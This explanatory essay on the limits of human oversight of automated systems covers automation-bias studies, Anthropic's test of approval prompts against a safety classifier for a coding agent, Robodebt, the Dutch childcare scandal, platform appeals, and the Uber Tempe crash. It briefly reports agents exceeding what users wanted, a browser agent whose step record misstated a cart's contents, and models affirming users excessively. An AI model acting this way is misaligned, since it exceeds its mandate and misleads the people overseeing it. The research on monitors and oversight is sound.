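Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair system and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. They also paid all participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

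The professionals' oversight did not prevent the generic system from discriminating, and they were as likely to follow it as the fair system. The fair system reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Participants tended to prefer applicants from their own country and overrode the fair system's suggestions in ways that matched their preferences. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team that ran the project, adds that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. This didn't help much, because they often acted on their own biases instead.

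The pay scheme complicates this result because it gave participants a reason to follow the generic system, which was more accurate than the fair one (about 92% against 85% in the banking version). But real recruiters and loan officers face similar pressure. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. So an overseer with the authority to reject an unfair ranking may not see doing so as part of the job.

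### Whether trained reviewers do better

Kahn and colleagues have some evidence that training helps. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

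Kahn and colleagues found that in the easier trials with AI advice, where participants could see everything they needed, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 18.2% and 8.3% after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser, human or AI, had been thoroughly tested.

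However, the two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for the cadets. This measure is crude because it can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. If it is roughly right, the cadets caught more of the AI's mistakes but wrongly overrode it about as often as the public did. With a very accurate system, wrongful overrides would be the more important problem, because most of the system's advice would be correct.

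The study also cannot show that training caused the difference, because West Point selects its students, the cadets did better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The result still suggests that automation bias varies a lot between groups, so a figure from the general public may not apply well to professionals.

### What the research adds up to

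*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives the most pessimistic reading. It examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Others set stricter conditions, such as a Washington State law that allows agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

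Green compared what these policies require people to do with the research on how people use algorithms. Green concluded that the vast majority of that research suggests people can't reliably perform any of the oversight functions the policies describe. The policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and those that discuss evidence usually express doubts. Green shares the concern that human oversight can legitimise faulty systems, and therefore prefers institutional oversight.

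*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that points in a similar direction. It pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Review could still be useful, since a doctor using software may do better than the doctor alone but worse than the software alone. The combination tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better, as the break-even formula would predict.

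A weakness of these studies is that many tested people who had little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts working on tasks from their own field. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, so it provides little evidence of what overseers do at work.

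Experts also accept wrong advice from AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the AI's estimate led them to change their judgment of whether a sample was above a 25% threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these and introduced one in 38. The automation bias rate was only about 7%, but the new mistakes still outnumbered the corrections. Time pressure didn't make such errors more common, although it seemed to make them larger.

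People caught about four in five simple errors in the emissions experiment, and experts doing familiar tasks resist bad advice fairly well, so Green's conclusion is too sweeping if it means that reviewers are useless. But the evidence does support Green's complaint about the policies, which usually assume a high catch rate without requiring anyone to measure it.

### Coding agents and approval fatigue

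Most experiments last an hour or less, while overseers may do the job for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use. Coding agents help fill this gap because a very large number of their users decide many times a day whether to approve an action before the agent takes it.

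A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and can run commands on the user's computer. Some commands are dangerous, such as those that delete a database or upload private code to a public site. Claude Code, a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the figure had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

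Users who approve 97% of commands may still be reading them all. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%. To find out whether users are paying attention, someone has to show them a command that they should refuse.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

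The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). An automatic classifier, a second AI system that judges each command before it runs, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. If Anthropic had required both checks, human approval would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, to 89.6%, while interrupting the user at every command.

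Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. The test didn't include anyone whose only job was to review commands. Anthropic's data from real use also favor the classifier but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

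The classifier makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, though the agent usually needs just one more attempt after a wrongly blocked command. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

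Many users had already stopped approving each step because they found it tedious, so the safeguard protected them less than its designers intended. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts entirely. Nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules to allow certain commands without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

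But users who approve less aren't necessarily paying less attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, based on millions of interactions. Experienced users more often let the agent run without approving each action, but they monitored it as it ran and interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. This is encouraging, but the study doesn't show how many errors they caught this way.

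### What raises the catch rate

Supporters of oversight can fairly reply that these results come from badly designed review, since a person who has just clicked "approve" 50 times can't be expected to make good decisions. Review can be improved in several ways, though there is less evidence for them than their popularity suggests.

The overseer can decide before seeing the AI's answer, as when a manager forms a provisional view of an applicant before seeing the score. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the advice and verify it independently. The cadets and the pathology experts gave their own answers first, while the radiologists saw the AI's rating from the start. Wrong advice seems to have swayed the cadets and pathology experts much less often than the radiologists. But the tasks were very different,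 and neither the cadet study nor the pathology study had a comparison group that saw the advice first. Deciding first also takes as long as doing the job without AI, and a person who has committed to an answer may defend it against good advice.

Another approach is to send reviewers fewer, better-chosen cases. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. If the reviewer from the worked example checks everything, the total number of errors rises to about 258. Now suppose a filter picks out the 500 most doubtful outputs, which contain 60 of the errors. The reviewer corrects 24 of those and adds about nine, so the total falls to 85. The reviewer also has 20 times as long for each case, which might raise the catch rate, but the other 40 errors never reach a person.

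Under selective prediction, an AI system withholds its answer when it is unsure and leaves the case to the person. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, cases where the clinicians missed a real problem. A hospital would have to decide whether to accept that trade-off, since a missed illness often does more harm than a false alarm.

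A coding agent can also ask less often by presenting a whole plan for approval before it starts, a mode that Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. A rejection doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake, because they may just prefer another approach, but people are evidently reading the plans. Plan approval can't catch a dangerous command that the agent improvises later, so it works best alongside some check on individual actions.

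Better explanations have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, studied an agent that does tasks in a web browser and shows the user a record of its steps. In one session, the record listed three items added to a food order, and the participant believed it, although the cart contained only two. When 12 participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten ended up with a wrong answer.

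The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, so that people could check each one. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. That extra confidence is a warning that a clear explanation can make people think they have checked something when they have only understood it. A study this small could easily have failed to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

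Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of explanation in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI was against an ethnic group. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts.

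The charts didn't make people more accurate. Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. They agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the charts and 56.6% with them, a difference small enough to be chance, so the charts didn't clearly reduce automation bias. Participants also found the version with charts harder to use.

Daish and colleagues found that the gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates shrank from 26.6 percentage points when participants worked alone to 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the charts. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts, and gaps due to luck shrink as the number of decisions grows. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues judged from a simulation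 beforehand that the unequal numbers wouldn't distort the results, but the pattern they found is so close to what luck would produce that it is weak evidence for the charts.

Finally, a deployer can plant test errors among the real cases, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. Anthropic used it to measure its testers and didn't examine whether planted errors make people more careful. Such tests might, if reviewers know any case could be a test. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and planted cases are one way to produce that data.

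Even if planting errors doesn't improve reviewers' attention, it supplies the numbers needed for the break-even formula. It would also let an inspector run the performance test that Langer, Lazar and Baum described, instead of only going through a checklist. About 90 planted errors are enough to measure a catch rate near 40% to within ten percentage points. To measure a wrongful-override rate of about 2% to within one point, the deployer would need to track the reviewer's decisions on roughly 750 outputs known to be correct.

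## What review gives the person affected: appeal, reasons and someone responsible

A reviewer who catches few errors can still help the person the decision affects. Suppose software stops a man's unemployment benefit because he missed an appointment, and he missed it because he was in hospital. An official with the same data would have made the same decision, but the man can tell the official where he was.

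Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, distinguish three ways oversight is supposed to make decisions fairer. It can reduce errors and bias, keep a person accountable, and bring in empathy for individual circumstances. In their example of empathy, a teacher extends a struggling student's deadlines after learning that the student has been caring for siblings. They conclude that the AI Act only partly provides for these aims.

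Each of these aims requires something different. To consider a missing fact, an official needs contact with the person and the power to reopen the case, preferably before payments stop. To give reasons, the official must know how the system reached its result. To make an exception, the official needs legal discretion. If the rules end a benefit after a missed appointment, whatever the cause, a sympathetic official can't help. Accountability requires someone with real control over the system, often a senior manager rather than the official handling the case.

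Review after a decision can give people a hearing, reasons and an exception, but usually one person at a time. Prior approval by a clerk who sees only the system's own data provides none of these.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what people can lose when a government removes the official they could have talked to. The government set up the scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It began with pilots in 2015, went fully online in September 2016 and ran until late 2019. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces long extracts from the report.

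The welfare department compared the earnings employers had reported to the tax office with the earnings people had declared while on benefits. If the two differed, the department told the person by letter to explain the difference online. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. It then recorded an overpayment for every fortnight in which this average exceeded what a person could earn before losing benefit.

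A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefit for the other half, averaging A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The software would record A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and the department would demand repayment although she had reported her income truthfully. The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so the method was unlawful as well as inaccurate.

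Before Robodebt, the department had compared the same kinds of data for years, but it used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Robodebt dropped most of this work and left people to disprove debts dating back up to five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

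Removing the officers made a much larger scheme possible. The original plan was for 866,857 reviews, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. By late 2016, the department was sending 20,000 letters a week. The pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have foreseen that the software would average the earnings of many people who had never explained them.

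Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) puts the total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. Several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The Royal Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". It found that in 2014 government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging, but the proposal sent to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and stated that no change in the law was needed.

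Whether a human-oversight mandate would have prevented this depends on what the mandate required. In 2015, the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the person didn't respond. A rule that an official must approve each debt would have allowed this version. Requiring an official to contact the person and establish their fortnightly earnings before demanding money would have stopped most of the false debts, though it would also have made the scheme too slow to produce the promised savings. Google's objection that review delays a system is correct here, but the delay would have protected people.

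### Why successful appeals didn't stop the scheme

People could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members could hear new facts and replace the department's decision. Carney calculates that only about one debt in 2,000 got that far. People first had to go through two rounds of internal review, and the department sometimes avoided or delayed making the formal decision that would have let them appeal. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so many people couldn't see what was wrong with it.

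Tribunal members ruled many times that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. Carney, who made some of the early rulings as a tribunal member, counts about 210 decisions against the scheme. The Royal Commission found 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected averaging for all or part of a debt, according to a minister's interview in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that another 114 decisions accepted averaging without considering the relevant law.

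The department corrected the debts of the people who had won but kept using the method on everyone else. It didn't appeal the rulings to the tribunal's higher level, where a decision would have become public. At the Royal Commission, the manager of the department's appeals branch said a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That was about 33 decisions per person. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court's finding that the government could have avoided the hardship to so many people by heeding the rulings or appealing them to a court.

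Institutional oversight did no better at first. The Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 and reported that its rules accurately captured the legal requirements. Department staff had contributed heavily to that report, and ministers then cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful. This is a problem for proposals to replace individual review with audits, because an auditor also needs independent information and must be willing to contradict the agency.

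The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation of any automated process, published rules that outside experts could examine, and a body with the power to audit such systems. A new tribunal has since replaced the old one and can publish important rulings and refer recurring problems to ministers and agencies, which have three months to report what they have done in response.

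Carney thinks these reforms protect individuals fairly well but that nothing guarantees an agency will fix the underlying system. Carney tests this by imagining a scheme with every feature of Robodebt except its illegality. Court cases on a point of law ended Robodebt after more than three years, so a lawful scheme with equally bad arithmetic might have lasted longer.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

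Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay large amounts of childcare benefit, even though officials were involved throughout. From 2013, it used a model to score applications for risk, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials then reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), these officials received no information about why the model had given a high score.

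These officials couldn't give parents reasons because they didn't know the reasons themselves. They also worked under a strict interpretation of the law, under which a family could lose its benefit for the whole year over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the result an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month.

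An official already reviewed each high-risk application, so a mandate requiring only that review would have changed nothing. A duty to explain the score might have exposed the use of nationality sooner. It wouldn't have helped a family that lost its whole benefit over one missing document, since people had chosen that policy and could have enforced it without a model. The case is therefore stronger evidence that reviewers need discretion and information than that AI caused the scandal. Carney cites the legal scholar Bouwmeester, who blames similar failures in several countries partly on secrecy, complicated redress procedures and a lack of legal aid.

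### How often appeals succeed

The largest set of figures on appeals comes from social media and online shopping. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or leave up something they reported. The platform must reconsider the decision for free and can't use only automated tools to do so. Users can also go to an independent dispute body, but its decisions aren't binding.

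Users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in the Digital Services Act's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates from the platforms' filings that platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the clothing seller SHEIN. None of these figures shows how much a person contributed to each reversal, or whether software had made the original decision.

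A 39% reversal rate doesn't mean that 39% of all the platforms' decisions were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal a bad decision. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly, and users appeal one in five of the wrong removals and one in 50 of the correct ones. The platform receives 100 justified appeals and 190 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 34% of the appealed removals, although only 5% of all removals were wrong. The other 400 wrongly removed posts would stay down because nobody appealed.

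With the reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 40% of errors and wrongly overturns 2% of correct decisions, the reversal rate would be only about 15%. A low rate can mean that the original decisions were good, that the reviewers are bad, or that many complaints have no merit. Maynard reports that YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the same six months, although YouTube itself decides which complaints count as manifestly unfounded.

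Even this mediocre reviewer does more good than harm, correcting 40 errors and adding about four. Errors are more common among the decisions people complain about, so the error rate in the reviewed cases is far above the break-even point. This is a good argument for reviewing decisions on request rather than reviewing all of them, at least when people know about the decision and can wait for a review.

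The outcome of an appeal doesn't reliably show whether the first decision was sound. A platform may reverse a careful decision because a seller sends a safety certificate it had never seen, and a tribunal may uphold a faulty one. In 416 Robodebt appeals decided between July 2016 and March 2018, the tribunal set aside 34% of the debts and left 64% unchanged, according to figures given to the Australian Senate and reported by YourLifeChoices. In 2019, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data couldn't establish a debt at all. Some of the 416 debts may have rested on other evidence, but the success rate of appeals badly understated the problem.

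Users win most disputes at Appeals Centre Europe, a certified independent dispute body, but mostly by default. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions on disputes with six social media platforms, 88% of which went against the platform. In 7,378 cases (72% of the total), the platform hadn't supplied the content in question, so the centre ruled for the user by default. When it could examine the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. For account suspensions the figure was 35%, based on fewer than 150 cases. YouTube told Courthouse News that it wouldn't share user data with the centre without an agreement that protected users' privacy.

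Winning an appeal may not change the outcome either. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a German dispute body that co-wrote the analysis. The final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. Deployers and regulators should record how often a successful appeal leads to a remedy. They also need to re-examine a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed to estimate the error rate.

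### The moral crumple zone

Accountability is the aim most likely to backfire, because a named overseer is also a convenient person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blame falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened, and this protects the technological system.

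Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The operators believed there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the instruments the operators relied on gave them a false picture. Plant managers had also known for weeks about the recurring blockage that set off the accident. The operators made mistakes, but other people had made those mistakes likely.

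A human-oversight mandate could create such a position by law. Corrêa and colleagues count it as an advantage that oversight makes it easier to assign liability to particular overseers. This may be unfair, for the reason Elish gives. If a clerk has 20 seconds for each loan refusal, as in the earlier example, the signature would identify the clerk as someone to blame but not the manager who set the pace. If clerks had signed every Robodebt notice, the inquiry might have spent more time on them and less on the ministers and senior officials who approved the scheme.

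This is a reason to match responsibility to control, and a mandate can help. Article 26 of the AI Act requires training, authority and support for the people who oversee a system, so a clerk who never received them can more easily point to the employer's failure.

Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, a legal scholar, offers a more precise test for civil liability under Spanish and French law. As summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), an overseer had effective control only if four conditions were met:

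- access to the relevant information
- a working understanding of the system
- a real possibility of contradicting it
- the power to intervene

The clerk with 20 seconds probably fails at least the third condition, regardless of the job description. Silva Urdaneta treats records of what happened as evidence about control, not as control itself. A complete log of 10,000 clicks could prove that the clerk never had time to disagree.

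To win a case, the injured person would have to show that poor oversight caused the harm, which is difficult when even a careful overseer misses many errors. Silva Urdaneta suggests that courts could sometimes use the doctrine of loss of chance, which compensates people for losing an opportunity to avoid harm. For example, if proper review would have caught 40% of errors like the one that cost an applicant €10,000, a court might award about €4,000. To calculate this, the court would need to know how often proper review catches such errors, which deployers seldom measure.

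Silva Urdaneta also argues that when the overseer lacked control, a court must work out who controlled the conditions that mattered, rather than automatically holding the deployer or provider liable. This is fairer to the companies, but the injured person still faces the problem Gondwe described, with responsibility spread across several organisations. A mandate that names an overseer without requiring usable records may not solve that problem.

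Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the usual picture of one person supervising one machine is the problem. On this view, good oversight depends on the relationships that professionals who use a system have with one another, with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. Professionals learn to recognise mistakes partly by arguing with colleagues, and a confident AI answer can make them less likely to ask for a second opinion. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did.

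Banks's argument is mainly theoretical, but it fits Robodebt well. Tribunal members understood the error, yet their rulings didn't change the system. The department hadn't consulted welfare organisations about how the scheme would affect people, and the Royal Commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems and get a response. A regulator can't easily inspect the quality of a working relationship, but it can require a deployer to send overseers' reports and successful appeals to someone with the power to change or suspend the system, and to record what that person did.

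## Cars and aircraft: when a person is too slow or is the source of error

An appeal can restore a benefit months after a wrong decision, but it can't undo a collision. In a moving vehicle, a person can help only if they notice the danger, understand it and act before it is too late:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time available

Suppose a car's software fails to react to an obstacle 60 metres ahead while the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The car will hit the obstacle in two seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long people take to resume control, almost all in driving simulators. The average was 2.72 seconds, falling to 2.25 in the most urgent situations. Even a driver who took 2.25 seconds would only start to brake or steer a quarter of a second after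 the crash.

The time available is less than two seconds, because the car also needs distance to stop. With hard braking on a dry road (about 9 m/s²), it needs 50 metres from this speed, which leaves 10 metres, or a third of a second, for the decision. Automatic braking can react that fast. A driver who takes 2.25 seconds would need to start reacting about 118 metres from the obstacle. Drivers holding a phone or other device took 3.61 seconds on average, so they would need to start about 158 metres away.

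A late response can still reduce the harm. Zhang and colleagues cite one experiment in which people took only 0.87 seconds to brake for an obvious red stop sign. A driver who reacted that quickly would still hit the obstacle, but at about 61 km/h instead of 108 km/h.

The averages probably overstate how well people take over. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that crashes come from unusually slow responses, which an average hides. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and the review measured how soon they acted, not how well. Participants who had to take over twice were about a second faster the second time, but drivers get no practice run before a real emergency.

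An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite suggests that 10 seconds is enough for a driver to take over. The United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping allow about the same. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over and must wait at least 10 seconds for a response before it begins to stop the car. If a collision is imminent, however, the system must brake or steer by itself. The EU regulates cars through vehicle law instead of Article 14, and has required automatic emergency braking in all new cars since July 2024. The braking works without the driver's approval, though the driver can override it.

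### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

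| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
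| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and starts a one-second delay before any braking | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

The software had more than five seconds to predict Herzberg's path but never did so correctly. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

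Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no warning that the delay had begun. If the software then calculated that the braking it was allowed to use couldn't prevent a crash, it didn't brake hard even to soften the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

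The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo worried that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber's design relied on a person to act in about a second, in place of an automatic safeguard that would probably have saved her.

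But the operator could have acted sooner. NTSB investigators found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid her. The operator had spent 34% of the trip looking down while the car was moving, and records showed that her phone was streaming video throughout. The investigators considered her inattention a typical result of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly because it seldom fails. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times.

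The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly, and Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber later returned to two-person crews and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed a camera that alerts operators who look away, though this reduces their privacy.

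Arizona required a form of human oversight. Under a 2015 executive order, someone inside or outside the car had to direct its movement if necessary. From 1 March 2018, a company testing an empty car also had to state in writing that the car could bring itself to a reasonably safe stop if its software failed. Uber didn't have to submit this statement because its car had an operator on board. The state accepted the operator's presence in place of evidence about the car, although it also had no process for checking the statements.

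Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers disputed that she had been watching the video and said she was reading work messages on another phone. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She had clearly neglected her job, but the outcome also fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, since Uber designed the job and faced no criminal trial.

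### Driverless taxis

Driverless cars now provide enough data to compare them with human drivers. Most of it comes from Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, and runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The latest insurer-backed comparison is *Rise of the machines* (2026), by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers.

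The researchers compared Waymo's crashes, taken from federally required reports, with human drivers' crashes in police records, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. The study covered 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024, against 222 billion miles of human driving, as Lewinsky reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its injury-crash rate was 81% lower.

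Waymo's more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. The company counts about 180 crashes in which anyone was hurt, compared with about 1,020 that average human drivers would have had. It counts about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Both comparisons include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The two sources differ most over San Francisco and Austin. The IIHS city figures below come from ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) and Benzinga (2026).

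| City | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | Injury crashes, to June 2026 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

Waymo had driven few miles in Austin by the end of 2024, so the IIHS figure for that city is very uncertain. In San Francisco, the sources count different crashes over different periods, and the human baseline probably matters too. Waymo reasonably assumes that busy central streets are more dangerous, so it adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This makes the comparison fairer if the adjustment is right, but it also adds an assumption.

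Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, its injury rate would still be about 74% lower than that of human drivers. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so having newer cars explains little of Waymo's lower claim rate.

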